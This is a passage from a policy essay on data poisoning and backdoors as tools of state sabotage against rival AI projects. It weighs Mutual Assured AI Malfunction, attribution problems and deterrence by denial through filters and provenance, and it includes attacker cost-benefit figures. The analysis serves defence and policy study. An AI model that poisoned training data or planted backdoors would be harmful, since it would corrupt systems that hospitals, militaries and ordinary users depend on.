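The discussion so far has treated data poisoning as an attack that states want to deter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents it as one of the threats that states could use to deter a rival from trying to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that succeeded might dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of such a system might endanger everyone, itself included. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and because every state expects this, none should dare to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between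 the great powers.

They set out a ladder of increasingly drastic steps. The last column below is an estimate of what the target would know.

| Step | Example | What the target would know |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Reading a developer's internal messages | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders tamper with training data or the model's parameters | That the model is disappointing |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | That somebody attacked, but perhaps not who |
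| Physical attack | A missile strike on the data centre | Usually who did it |
| Wider hostilities | Threats to targets unrelated to AI | Who did it |

Data poisoning is near the bottom of the escalation ladder because it is covert. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training involves chance and that its results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary training failure. They also expect this kind of attack to cause little diplomatic trouble.

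In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves a little at a time, so a developer can keep advancing without taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. Replies posted under the article, one apparently by an author of the original paper, propose drawing a clear line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They add that this would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. This is a better line than "superintelligence", but developers can hand over research to AI gradually, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show how much of the research humans still do.

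Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a state could hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and that rivals might misjudge even one that isn't hidden. Defenders of MAIM answer that the largest projects need enormous concentrations of chips, which states can watch and cripple. They want governments to keep these projects visible and vulnerable, if necessary by agreeing to centralise their chips and let others inspect them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. With present technology, the defenders have the stronger argument, but it would weaken if training no longer needed such large sites.

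A state threatening sabotage can easily identify its target, because a giant data centre has an address and an owner. The target's owner will find it harder to identify the saboteur, and Wildeford and Delaney expect this to get harder still, since advanced AI could imitate another country's code and communications. They also think MAIM threats may lack credibility because the victim might retaliate ferociously. In 2018, for example, the United States left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A saboteur that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation, so its threat to act is more credible. However, anonymous sabotage may not deter anyone.

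### Sabotage that looks like an accident

Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while, according to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. While the operation remained secret, it could hinder Iran's nuclear programme but could not deter Iran from continuing it, because Iranian leaders did not know that anyone was punishing them.

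Hidden sabotage might still discourage a state by making its projects fail more often. Suppose a training project costs $10 billion and is worth $25 billion if it works. With an 80% chance of success, the expected profit is $10 billion. If sabotage cuts that chance to 30%, the project loses $2.5 billion on average, and a government that has watched several attempts fail may give up. This is deterrence by denial, and it discourages harmless projects as readily as dangerous ones because the government never learns which kind its rival objects to.

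The saboteur could privately claim responsibility. To prove that it wasn't taking credit for an accident, it would have to reveal something only the culprit could know, such as the trigger for a backdoor. That would help the developer repair the model and give the developer's government a confession it could publish.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose making each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Deterrence would then not depend on identifying who carried out a particular attack. They hope this will stop states from misreading an attack and escalating needlessly.

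A public threat of sabotage may also make states misread accidents. Suppose that 30% of very large training runs fail for innocent reasons and that 90% of sabotaged ones fail. If a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival tampered with a particular run, a failure raises that estimate to about 14%. If the rival has announced that it is ready to sabotage such projects, and the government therefore starts from a 40% chance, the same failure raises the estimate to about 67%. The evidence from the computers is the same in both cases, but the announcement has made the rival the likely culprit for something it may not have done.

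Governments have acted on mistaken suspicions before. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, intruders copied sensitive data from Defense Department computers. Investigators at first blamed Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Twenty years later, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the supposed hackers were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch.

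False suspicion also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a state that expects to be blamed for its rival's accidents gains less by holding back. If several countries are known to sabotage AI projects, each can expect suspicion to fall on the others too, as in the model by Baliga and colleagues. For example, a third country could poison an American project during a crisis and reasonably expect Washington to suspect China.

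### Making the attack fail

Deterrence by denial avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require identifying the attacker. A filter that removes a poisoned page works equally well whether a ministry, a marketing firm or a student wrote it. It also works against attacks that nobody notices, and if it makes a mistake, the developer loses some good data but doesn't start a dispute with an innocent country. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists denial as one of three means of deterrence that the attribution problem does not greatly hinder.

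Entanglement, another of the three, means that the attacker would suffer from its own attack. Poisoned text on the open web creates some entanglement, because developers in the attacker's country may collect the same page. The attacker can warn its own companies, but each warning is another document that might leak. Entanglement gives no protection against a backdoor whose trigger appears only on American vehicles.

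The third is a normative taboo, a widely shared belief that some attacks are unacceptable. It might hold back officials who would be ashamed to poison a hospital's model even in secret. States share no such belief about data poisoning in general, and at least one American military lawyer has publicly recommended it.

Much of denial consists of familiar precautions, such as provenance records, filters and tests before release. Using two models can also help if a commander acts only when both agree. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each model, the chance of corrupting both is 1%, but only if the models learned from separate data. If both developers used the same web archive, one set of poisoned pages might corrupt both models, and the chance could be close to 10%.

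The main limit of denial is that poisoning can be so cheap. An attacker has reason to try whenever

s × V > c

where s is the chance of success, V is the value of success and c is the cost of trying. If a ministry pays a contractor $20,000 for 250 pages and success would be worth $10 million, it is worth trying unless the chance of success is below 0.2%. A defence that stops 99% of such attacks is excellent protection, but it won't discourage the ministry. With an operation that costs $5 million, such as recruiting and running an insider, any defence that pushes the chance of success below 50% is enough.

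Defences still make punishment more effective. With a 10% chance of success, the cheap attack has an expected profit of $980,000. If the attacker has a 6% chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed about $16 million to deter them. Cutting the chance of success to 1% reduces the expected profit to $80,000 and the necessary penalty to about $1.3 million. A government that can't risk imposing severe penalties, or can't be sure enough who was responsible to justify them, therefore gains a good deal from helping developers clean their data.

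Good defences deter an attacker only if it knows they are good. A developer can publish the results of independent tests without explaining how its filters work, but a government that buys thousands of poisoned pages may never read those results. Its contractor may not care about them either, because it gets paid for the pages whether or not any model learns from them.

Deterrence by denial doesn't help much when the attacker mainly wants an army to distrust its own software. Only a convincing way to check the system would restore confidence, and nobody can yet prove that a large model has no backdoor.

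Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that cybersecurity strategies based mainly on defence and resilience are proving inadequate because attackers backed by powerful states adapt faster than defenders. This is a good reason not to abandon punishment, but a weaker reason to shift effort towards it in poisoning cases, where filters are imperfect but governments often can't support an accusation.

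Denial also conflicts with MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could harden its AI projects against sabotage and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who tried it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid some of that hardening, because a project that nobody can stop could frighten a rival into a desperate attack. They are thinking mainly of data centres buried underground, but making a training corpus impossible to poison would also remove one of the more covert ways to stop a project, leaving rivals with overt ones. A government that accepted their argument would have to protect the data behind its hospitals, banks and ordinary chatbots while leaving its most advanced training runs open to attack, even though those runs often produce the models that hospitals and banks later use.
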